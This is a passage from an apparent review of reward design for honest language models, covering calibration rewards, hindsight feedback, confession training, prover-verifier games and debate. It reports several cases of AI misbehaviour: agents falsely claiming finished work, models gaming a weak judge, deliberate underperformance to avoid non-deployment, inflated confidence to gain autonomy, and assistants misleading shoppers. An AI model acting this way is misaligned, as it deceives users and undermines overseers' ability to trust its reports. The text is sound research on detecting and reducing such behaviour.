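Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require a bad grader. Suppose an agent always reads every file during training because the collections are small. Its claim to have read everything is then always true, so training can't distinguish an agent that reports what it did from one that always ends by claiming a complete review. The difference appears only when a user provides a collection so large that the agent stops early. The remedy would then be to include longer jobs in training. If the cause is instead a grader that can't see what the agent did,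 the remedy is to show the grader the log.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet they were misleading in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. Perhaps the training on impossible tasks didn't carry over to possible but tedious ones, or perhaps another part of training outweighed it.

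The causes of the other failures are even less certain. OpenAI still has to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within scope and reporting its actions. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack did not cover earlier incidents during training, and The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. Rewards may not explain the rejected research papers, since the agents may simply not have been good enough at research. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train copies of the same agent on different rewards and give them the same long jobs.

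## Experiments that reward correctness and accurate confidence

Researchers have made such comparisons on a smaller scale, using short questions with known answers. They train copies of one model on different rewards, then measure how often each copy is right and whether its stated confidence matches that rate. An answer key replaces the rater, so a preference for agreement or confident prose can't affect the reward.

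### What an answer key fixes and what it misses

The simplest verifiable reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with no earlier post-training, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, leaving the model with incomplete evidence. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 56.1% to 72.9%. In Wen and colleagues' study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers from a model trained on correctness than from one trained on approval.

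Most requests have no answer key, though, and the keys that exist may contain mistakes. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and in 57% of the virology questions it sampled. Training with a faulty key rewards the model for repeating the key's mistakes. The check can also be too literal. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly, so "NYC" would be marked wrong if the key had "New York City".

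Training on correctness can also change behaviour on tasks outside the training. Ravikumar describes experiments in which Yin and colleagues gave models requests that needed a tool, such as a search function, when no suitable tool was available and the right response was to say so. Reinforcement learning on reasoning made the models more likely to call a tool they didn't have, even when they were trained only on school mathematics problems, without tools. Instructions in the prompt barely helped. DPO reduced these calls but also made the models less useful.

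Ravikumar explains the effect as a result of training: a model rewarded only for producing the right number learns to always produce something. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the effect, because Yin and colleagues saw the same thing when they only prompted a model to reason, without further training. On a separate benchmark of 20 datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning were on average 24% worse at declining questions they should have declined, though that average comes from only two pairs of models.

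### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model can learn spelling from patterns that recur across millions of documents, but it can't work out a person's birthday from patterns. It has to have seen the date, preferably more than once. They prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will sometimes produce invalid ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. A model that always replied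 "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher average score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher, even though the other never misleads anyone.

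The same grading is common in the tests that developers use to compare finished models. Ravikumar lists four well-known ones, covering general knowledge, common sense, programming and school mathematics, and none gives any credit for declining to answer. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 25% on average and "I don't know" scores nothing. A developer who picks the version with the best scores therefore tends to pick the one that guesses more. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the scoring of the main tests should change, because adding a few special tests for made-up answers won't solve the problem while the main tests continue to penalize uncertainty.

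Other parts of post-training can outweigh the incentive described in this argument. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Rewards for admitting ignorance

The simplest remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the developer chooses. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

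$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer. With a 60% chance, it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and does better to decline.

The drawback is that the model withholds some answers that would have been right. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 30, and 20% on each of the last 30, and it can distinguish the three groups.

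| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Withheld | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 56 | 14 | 30 | 6 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | 38 | 2 | 60 | 24 |

The first step is worthwhile, since it removes 24 errors and loses only six right answers. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 removes another 12 errors but loses 18 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone is available to handle the withheld questions.

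*TruthRL* (2025) trained models with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and compared the result with right-or-wrong grading. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model can't answer a question, the group might contain three replies of "I don't know" and five wrong answers. Under right-or-wrong grading all eight score 0, so the model learns nothing. With the penalty, the average is −0.625, and GRPO reinforces the "I don't know" replies because they score above it. If the group contains a correct answer, right-or-wrong grading puts "I don't know" below the average, and the model learns to abstain less. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore only discourage abstention. In the experiments it quickly drove abstention almost to zero, while training with the penalty preserved a meaningful amount.

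Few models would do well under such a penalty unless they were trained for it. Ravikumar cites an index by Jackson and colleagues that also subtracts 1 for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it, and the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

The penalty works only as well as the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that is wrongly 95% confident will answer at almost any threshold. A fixed threshold also treats all wrong answers as equally serious, although a wrong answer matters much more in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz. If the model stated its confidence instead, each user could set their own threshold.

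### What post-training does to confidence

Two common ways to measure a language model's confidence are to look at the probability it gives to the words of its answer and to ask it for a number. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes the word probabilities towards good calibration, because a miscalibrated model would predict text less well. Later training often undoes this, and Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 among the evidence. They also cite a study by Tian and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF were better calibrated in the numbers they stated than in their word probabilities. A model can therefore look well or badly calibrated depending on the measure.

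Damani and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number and measured the expected calibration error. To calculate this error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. A score of 0 is perfect. Training on correctness alone lowered the error from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA, but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other tests covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

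The calibration error fell on HotpotQA only because more of the model's answers were right. After training, the model seems to have claimed near certainty almost every time. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 63%, and a model that always claimed to be 100% sure would have had an error of 0.37, which matches the result. On the other tests its accuracy was 53.9%, which would give 0.46, and this also matches. The model was already badly overconfident before training, with an average stated confidence of roughly 93%, and training removed what little doubt it had expressed.

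These claims of certainty were useless for deciding which answers to check. When comparing a random right answer with a random wrong one, the trained model stated higher confidence in the right one 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Nobody had trained it to state its confidence, though, and the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers did carry some information about its errors. They were higher for the right answer 72% of the time on HotpotQA, but only 52% of the time in mathematics.

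### Scoring stated confidence

To train a model to state its confidence accurately, a developer needs a proper scoring rule, under which honesty pays best. A standard one is the Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The penalty is (q − c)². If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

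$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the model's claimed confidence, q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Suppose that "three months" has a 60% chance of being the right answer to the tenant's question. An honest claim of 60% gets an average penalty of 0.24, and a claim of 90% gets 0.33. The square is essential because if the penalty were just the distance between q and c, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the lowest average penalty by claiming 100%.

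But the Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model can also choose its answer. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and zero for one that is certainly wrong. The model could therefore get a perfect score by giving the tenant a nonsensical notice period and reporting 0% confidence in it.

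Damani and colleagues therefore add the Brier penalty to the ordinary reward for being right. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

When the model states its true chance of being right, p, the average reward is now p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with an 80% chance earns 0.64, and "banana" earns 0. The two goals no longer conflict, because the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

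This reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that such rewards can be built by averaging over many thresholds. Each threshold t can stand for a user, with the matching penalty t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. When the model states 60%, it answers the users whose thresholds are below 60% and declines to answer the rest. If each user has weight 2(1 − t) and the model states confidence q, a right answer earns the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to q, which is 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses the integral of 2t over the same range, which is q². These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so training on them prepares the model for users with many different thresholds.

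### How well the combined reward works

The table shows Damani and colleagues' results for models trained on HotpotQA. The classifier in the third row is a second model they trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
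| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. In mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, its error was 0.21, half that of the model trained only for correctness but still a large gap between confidence and accuracy. The RLCR model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question, each with high confidence.

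Good calibration does not guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. A model that is right 62% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 62% confidence, but nobody could use that number to decide which answers to check. RLCR did somewhat better. When one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 69% of the time. RLCR's average Brier penalty was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for a constant 62%. This makes its confidence modestly useful to someone who wants to leave the model unattended and check only its doubtful answers.

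RLCR's reward improved calibration more than the uncertainty analysis it also encourages. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the RLCR model from doing this analysis, its error rose only to 0.09, and its answers became less than half as long.

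In one variation, Damani and colleagues had a model imitate 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR training in mathematics. This version had the best calibration of any, but its accuracy on subjects outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model rewarded only for correctness. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of its existing knowledge.

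### When the confidence penalty is too strong

Tan and colleagues tested whether models really learn to give wrong answers on purpose. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, with different rewards on four datasets. Two of these, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems. The other two are HotpotQA and a version of it with two paragraphs missing from each question. The table shows accuracy on the hard questions in each dataset. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, and its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit.

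| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

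Each scoring rule, used alone, reduced accuracy to almost nothing on every dataset, as expected from the "banana" argument. The RLCR reward preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

Adding a reward for correctness isn't always enough, as the last two rows show. With the Brier penalty doubled, an honest model earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so it would score higher by giving a certainly wrong answer with confidence 0. With the logarithmic score, the same happens below about 65%. Some models did answer "Unknown" with confidence 0. With the double penalty and missing paragraphs, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones.

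Answering "Unknown" to a question one can't answer is arguably good behaviour, and Tan and colleagues leave open how a reward should treat it. But on DeepMath the models also gave up on the easy questions, more than half of which the correctness-only model got right. Someone chatting with the models would notice this at once, but a developer who looked only at calibration would see an excellent score.

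A reward can be sound in theory and still train a model poorly. One reward in the comparison, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly at any level of confidence. Yet the model trained with it scored only 29.2% on hard DeepMath questions, 12.7 points below the model trained only for correctness. The proofs describe the best possible behaviour under a reward, which a small model may not reach in the training time available.

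Developers also have some choice over whether the remaining errors are overconfident or underconfident. Tan and colleagues designed a range of safe rewards, where some punish overconfidence more than underconfidence and others do the reverse. Models trained with them mostly erred in the intended direction, and correctness-only training produced the most overconfidence. A developer might sensibly prefer an agent that slightly understates its chances of being right if it acts before anyone checks its work.

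### When confidence buys autonomy

In all these experiments, the confidence a model states has no effect on what happens next. In practice, a company might let an agent act alone when it says it is at least 80% sure and send everything else to a person. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that if training also rewards the agent for acting alone, stating its true confidence is then no longer its best strategy.

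Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 0.6 and the company approves a task only if the agent reports a chance of at least 0.8. An honest report gets the task blocked. Reporting 0.8 adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the average Brier penalty, so the agent gains by exaggerating if approval adds more than 0.04 to its reward. If the true chance is 0.75, exaggerating adds only 0.0025 to the penalty. If approval adds 1 to the reward, the developer would have to multiply the Brier penalty by more than 25 to make exaggerating a net loss in the first case, and by more than 400 in the second.

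When an agent's chance of success on a task is below the threshold, it therefore can't be fully helpful, honest about its confidence and fully autonomous at the same time. It can attempt the best solution, report its true chance and accept being blocked, or it can attempt the same solution and exaggerate its chance. It can also switch to an easier version of the task that it can honestly claim to manage, but that version is less useful to the company.

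Approval thresholds can still work. Suppose the company will accept tasks with at least a 60% chance of success and knows that approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. It can set the threshold at 80%. Agents whose true chance is between 60% and 80% will claim 80%, while those below 60% would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval. The company approves the right tasks, although a claim of 80% can now mean a true chance anywhere from 60% to 80%. This method only works if the company knows what approval is worth and this value is the same for every task. If approval is worth more than 0.16, even a threshold of 100% lets some unsuitable tasks through.

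Training may also fail to produce the exaggeration. With a sharp threshold at 0.8, raising the stated confidence in a claim from 0.60 to 0.65 slightly lowers the reward and brings no benefit, so a model that changes in small steps could stay honest, as Lovén and colleagues acknowledge. But language models vary their answers during training, and one that occasionally says "80%" would receive the higher reward.

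A company could compare claims with results afterwards, but small exaggerations take a long time to detect. By one bound in the paper, about 150 comparable tasks are enough to detect a 20-point exaggeration with a 5% risk of error in either direction, and about 2,400 are enough for a 5-point exaggeration.

### The experiment and the two remedies

Lovén and colleagues tested the effect without training a model. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming, and collected up to 32 answers to each. A program then picked the answer with the best score, which combined the Brier penalty with a bonus for confidence above the approval threshold. They tested 540 combinations of the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

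Without the bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the Brier penalty. With the largest bonus, the penalty was 41% higher than without one. Confidence also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the selected answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. The results held for two other small open models.

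This is weaker support than the number of combinations suggests. The program picked answers above the threshold, as expected, because it received a bonus for doing so. It also had access to the correct answers, which no real approval system would have. The agent never reported anything strategically, because the researchers calculated its confidence from word probabilities. They had first asked the model to state its confidence as a number, but it gave 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of the payoffs, but whether agents learn to exaggerate when they train under such a rule is still an open question.

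The paper proposes two remedies. In the first, the company fixes the rules in advance, and the agent hands every task below the threshold to a person or a more capable system. This preserves honesty and gets the work done, but it assumes that whoever takes over is competent. It also requires enforcement, because the agent can still benefit from exaggerating, and the proof assumes that this enforcement exists.

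The second remedy uses a separate model, a critic, to state confidence and rewards it only for accuracy. Because approval doesn't affect the critic's reward, its training doesn't encourage exaggeration. However, the critic needs as much information about the agent's chances as the agent has, and any noise in its estimates lets some unsuitable tasks through.

Damani and colleagues' classifier is a rough test of whether a critic could do this. It read the correctness-only model's answers and predicted which were right, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other tests, close to RLCR's. That is encouraging, but the model wasn't trained to get a good rating from the classifier. If a developer rewarded an agent for getting past the critic, the agent could learn to produce work that only looks reliable, much as models trained against a reward model learn to write answers that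 look good. The critic would then need evidence that the agent can't manipulate, such as test results or a log of its actions.

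## Experiments that reward written rules, later outcomes and admitted faults

Questions such as how to word a letter to a landlord or whether a sister is owed an apology have no answer key. A developer who doesn't want to rely on approval can write down what a good answer should do and grade responses against that, collect feedback after the user knows the outcome, or train the assistant to report its own failures. Most experiments with these objectives used small models or narrow tasks.

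### Grading against written rules

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was the first well-known attempt to train an assistant on written principles. A model drafted an answer, criticised it against a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human raters' choices about harmlessness in training the reward model. Human raters supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers found the resulting assistant less harmful and less evasive, but they still used crowd workers' comparisons to measure this.

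In deliberative alignment, a 2024 method, OpenAI taught its reasoning models the text of its safety policies so that they could recall the relevant passage and reason about it before answering. A second model, with the policy in its prompt, graded the answers. OpenAI reported that the trained models resisted harmful requests better and refused fewer harmless ones, two goals that often conflict. The rules were about safety, so the result is weak evidence about whether answers on other subjects are correct.

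Today's documents cover much more than harm. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when the company, the developer and the user disagree, which is directly relevant to whether an agent stays within its authority. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining values and the reasons for them. Explanations help in situations nobody foresaw, but they give a grader less to check than a fixed rule.

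A written rule changes behaviour only if training or release tests enforce it. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy did not prevent the flattering GPT-4o update. When Anthropic graded relationship advice against its constitution, the next Claude model was about half as sycophantic in a stress test, though other changes may have contributed.

Rubrics also repeat their author's mistakes. Suppose a language model drafts the rubric for the tenant's question and overlooks the winter clause on page 9. The essential criterion then requires the answer "two months", and every answer that correctly gives three months loses points. Some human raters would have found the clause, so the raters' choices would at least have been split. But a lawyer could read the rubric, notice the error and correct it once, whereas nobody can find the same error by reading a reward model's parameters.

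### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a philosophical argument for this kind of training. It argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A narrow system should meet the standards of its task, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which is neither what the individual user prefers nor the whole of human morality. For example, a good assistant tells the tenant that she can leave in three months, even though she would rather hear two.

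The paper also argues that developers already train towards such standards, even though they describe the method as learning preferences. They ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful. A rater then judges each answer by that standard, and may personally have no use for either. This describes InstructGPT's raters fairly well, but it fits a user who clicks a heart at the end of a pleasant chat much less well. The argument therefore also gives a reason to trust raters' judgements more than user feedback.

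Even when the target changes, people still have to write the norms, decide which takes priority when two conflict, and judge whether an answer meets them. Ouyang and colleagues' raters prioritised helpfulness and truthfulness in one order during training and in the reverse order for the final evaluation. Both orders are defensible accounts of what a good assistant does, but they can favour different answers.

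Applying a norm can be as hard as choosing it. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed errors in assertive answers even though they were applying a norm rather than stating a preference. A norm helps a rater who has been answering the wrong question, but not one who understands the right question and can't tell which answer is true. Many of the failures in unattended use happen for the second reason.

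### Feedback after the outcome

A shopper may be pleased to hear that a television has 8K resolution, then annoyed to find after unpacking it that it doesn't. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) collects feedback at that later point. Its comparison models, which were trained on shoppers' satisfaction at the end of a chat, learned to claim features that the products lacked.

A user's rating at the end of a conversation depends on what they expect to happen, which depends partly on what the assistant has just told them, so the assistant can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. In the hindsight version, a simulator generates the outcome of the user's decision, and the user sees it before giving feedback. If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the assistant can still influence what the user buys, but not the simulated outcome of that purchase.

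In the main experiments, the same 70-billion-parameter model served as both the shopper and the simulator. The shopper now decided what to buy from each of two assistants and learned whether the chosen product had the feature they needed before saying which assistant gave the better service. The researchers trained the assistants on 10,000 such comparisons.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained assistants. Each person had one requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and those who had bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, after which buyers could keep or return the item.

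| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a developer. The two assistants received nearly the same ratings straight after the chat, so an A/B test that recorded only those ratings would not have shown that one of them misled people. A person's immediate rating correlated significantly with the quality of their decision for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not for the one that misled people.

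The study has a narrow scope. Participants chose questions from a short menu and read replies that the models had written in advance, and nobody spent their own money. The outcome was a single fact, whether the product had the feature, and the training had used the same fact. The experiment shows that feedback after the outcome works when the outcome is clear and arrives quickly. But a user may need months to find out whether advice about a quarrel was good, and even then may not be sure.

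*RLHS* includes a bound on how much a judge can miss by giving feedback too early. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the share of the possible difference in value that remains unseen after N + 1 steps is at most

$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

Suppose a step is a day and γ is 0.9. After one day, up to 90% of what matters may still lie ahead, and after 21 days, up to about 11%. The tenant's mistake comes to light only when the landlord asks for another month's rent, so a developer would have to wait a whole notice period for real feedback, but could avoid the wait by using a simulator.

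### How much depends on the simulator

A simulator can be inaccurate and still remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose a television lacks the feature a shopper wants, and the simulator gets this wrong a fraction e of the time, whatever the assistant said. A satisfied buyer gives a score of 1, a disappointed buyer gives −1, and a shopper who doesn't buy gives 0. A false claim that leads to a purchase then scores 2e − 1 on average, while telling the truth scores 0 because the shopper doesn't buy. Lying therefore scores better only if the simulator is wrong more than half of the time.

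The experiments support this reasoning. When the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model was the simulator, shoppers' decisions after PPO training had an average value of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. But looking up whether a television has 8K resolution is about the easiest thing to simulate. A simulator that consistently made a mistake, such as assuming that landlords never enforce winter clauses, would teach the assistant the same mistake.

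The simulated shoppers also have to behave like people. The researchers checked this in ten scenarios, each with 30 human participants, and the simulated shopper preferred the same store as the human majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a shopper that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

Training on hindsight lowered simulated shoppers' immediate satisfaction. With PPO, their average rating fell from about 4.9 out of 5 to about 3.8. Human participants' ratings barely fell, so the drop may be smaller with real customers, but a company that tracks satisfaction scores could judge the more honest assistant to be worse.

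Users also don't learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one conversation, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only option that qualified, although another with the same feature cost $770. The shopper bought the more expensive one, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. When the researchers gave simulated shoppers full information about all the options, which real customers seldom get, the gap between satisfaction and the value of the decision narrowed further.

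Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects, though the researchers trained the models only on shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training on hindsight. The hindsight model also refused 71% of requests to reveal private email addresses, compared with 62% for the original.

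### Reports rewarded only for honesty

Hindsight works only when somebody can observe or simulate the outcome. When an agent takes a shortcut that doesn't show in the result, the best source of information may be the agent itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report such shortcuts.

After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, the confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for passing and also be rewarded for admitting that it cheated.

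OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating or making things up. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong. The share of violations that it concealed or overlooked would be about 9% if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

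Another experiment measured directly how often the model admitted its violations. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge, which counted badly, accepted them. As training continued, the judge missed more of the violations in the main answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

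*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same weak judge could reward a trick in a task but honesty in the confession that follows. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, training favours the trick. A false confession might also fool the judge half of the time, but an honest one can point to the trick in the code, which even a weak judge can verify. Honesty therefore earns more reward as long as an honest confession succeeds more than half of the time.

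This argument works best for deliberate, visible tricks, such as a number in brackets that doesn't match the sentence, because they are easy to point to. An agent that had skimmed a file and half remembered its contents would have much less to point to. The argument also assumes that an admission is always easier to defend, but a judge who can't see the agent's log might accept a confident claim that everything went well.

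### What confessions miss

OpenAI attributes most of the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't recognise its mistake. An assistant that overlooks the winter clause will therefore not confess, because it has not detected any error in the letter. Confessions address whether an assistant is truthful about what it did, and they can reveal that it exceeded its authority, but they are a poor way to find factual errors.

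Confession training also changed the model's confessions less than one might expect. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. They were similar when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model more often stated plainly that it had failed an objective, while the earlier one was more often unsure whether anything was wrong. This helps people reading the confessions, but a model could improve in this way by checking its work more thoroughly, so we can't conclude that it became more willing to admit things it already knew.

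Results on one test seemed to get worse. The test measured whether the model would deliberately give wrong answers after being told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted giving incorrect answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases. A supervisor would still want to know the motive, because an agent that fails on purpose calls for a different response from one that can't solve the problem.

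They also compared confessions with reading the model's written reasoning. A monitor given the confession often did worse than one given the reasoning, though on some tests the confession helped. Many of these tests checked whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model, which a confession about broken instructions may not mention. Written reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still work when the model writes no reasoning.

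The judge doesn't need to know the correct answer, and a developer can add confessions to almost any training task. But OpenAI's trial was small, and a confession only reports a fault after it has occurred. In unattended use, something has to read the confession before an output such as a letter is sent. If a company blocks every action that comes with an admission and also rewards the agent for finishing, the agent again has an incentive to hide its faults, which scoring confessions separately was meant to remove. Lovén and colleagues' approval thresholds create the same problem for stated confidence.

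### Answers that a weaker judge can check

Another way to help a judge is to train the assistant to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI on primary-school mathematics problems with known answers, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

The experiment used two models from the GPT-4 family, a larger "prover" that writes solutions and a smaller "verifier" that estimates whether a solution is right. In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised two roles, depending on its prompt. It received the highest reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that did. The next verifier trained on solutions from both roles, so tricks that had worked in one round became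 less likely to work in the next.

The helpful prover should solve every problem in a way the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind should be able to get a wrong solution accepted. In the game, the verifier commits first and the prover responds. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes a prover that could implement any function from problems to solutions. No real network can do this, so in practice they looked for approximate versions.

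When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. When training included the verifier, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on, although no person had taken part in the training. The checkable prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The gap narrowed in later rounds.

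Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on whether anybody will read the solution and catch the remaining mistakes. For unattended work, the small verifier is perhaps the method's most useful product, because a company could use it to screen answers automatically.

In the sneaky role, the model's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and people got worse at catching them. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with a model trained to pass weak tests. Unlike that model, the helpful prover is rewarded for correctness first and persuasion second. But the same network plays both roles, so a developer who used this method would also train it to write convincing wrong answers on request. The method requires known answers too, which are much easier to get for school mathematics than for legal advice.

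### Debate

In debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. In the tenant's case, one model would argue that the answer is two months, the other would quote page 9, and a judge who had not read the lease could decide between them.

The results Kirchner and colleagues review are mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not improve the accuracy of human judges with limited time. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debaters trained only to be persuasive could help both people and weaker models reach the right answer, which suggests that persuasion does less harm when an opponent argues back.

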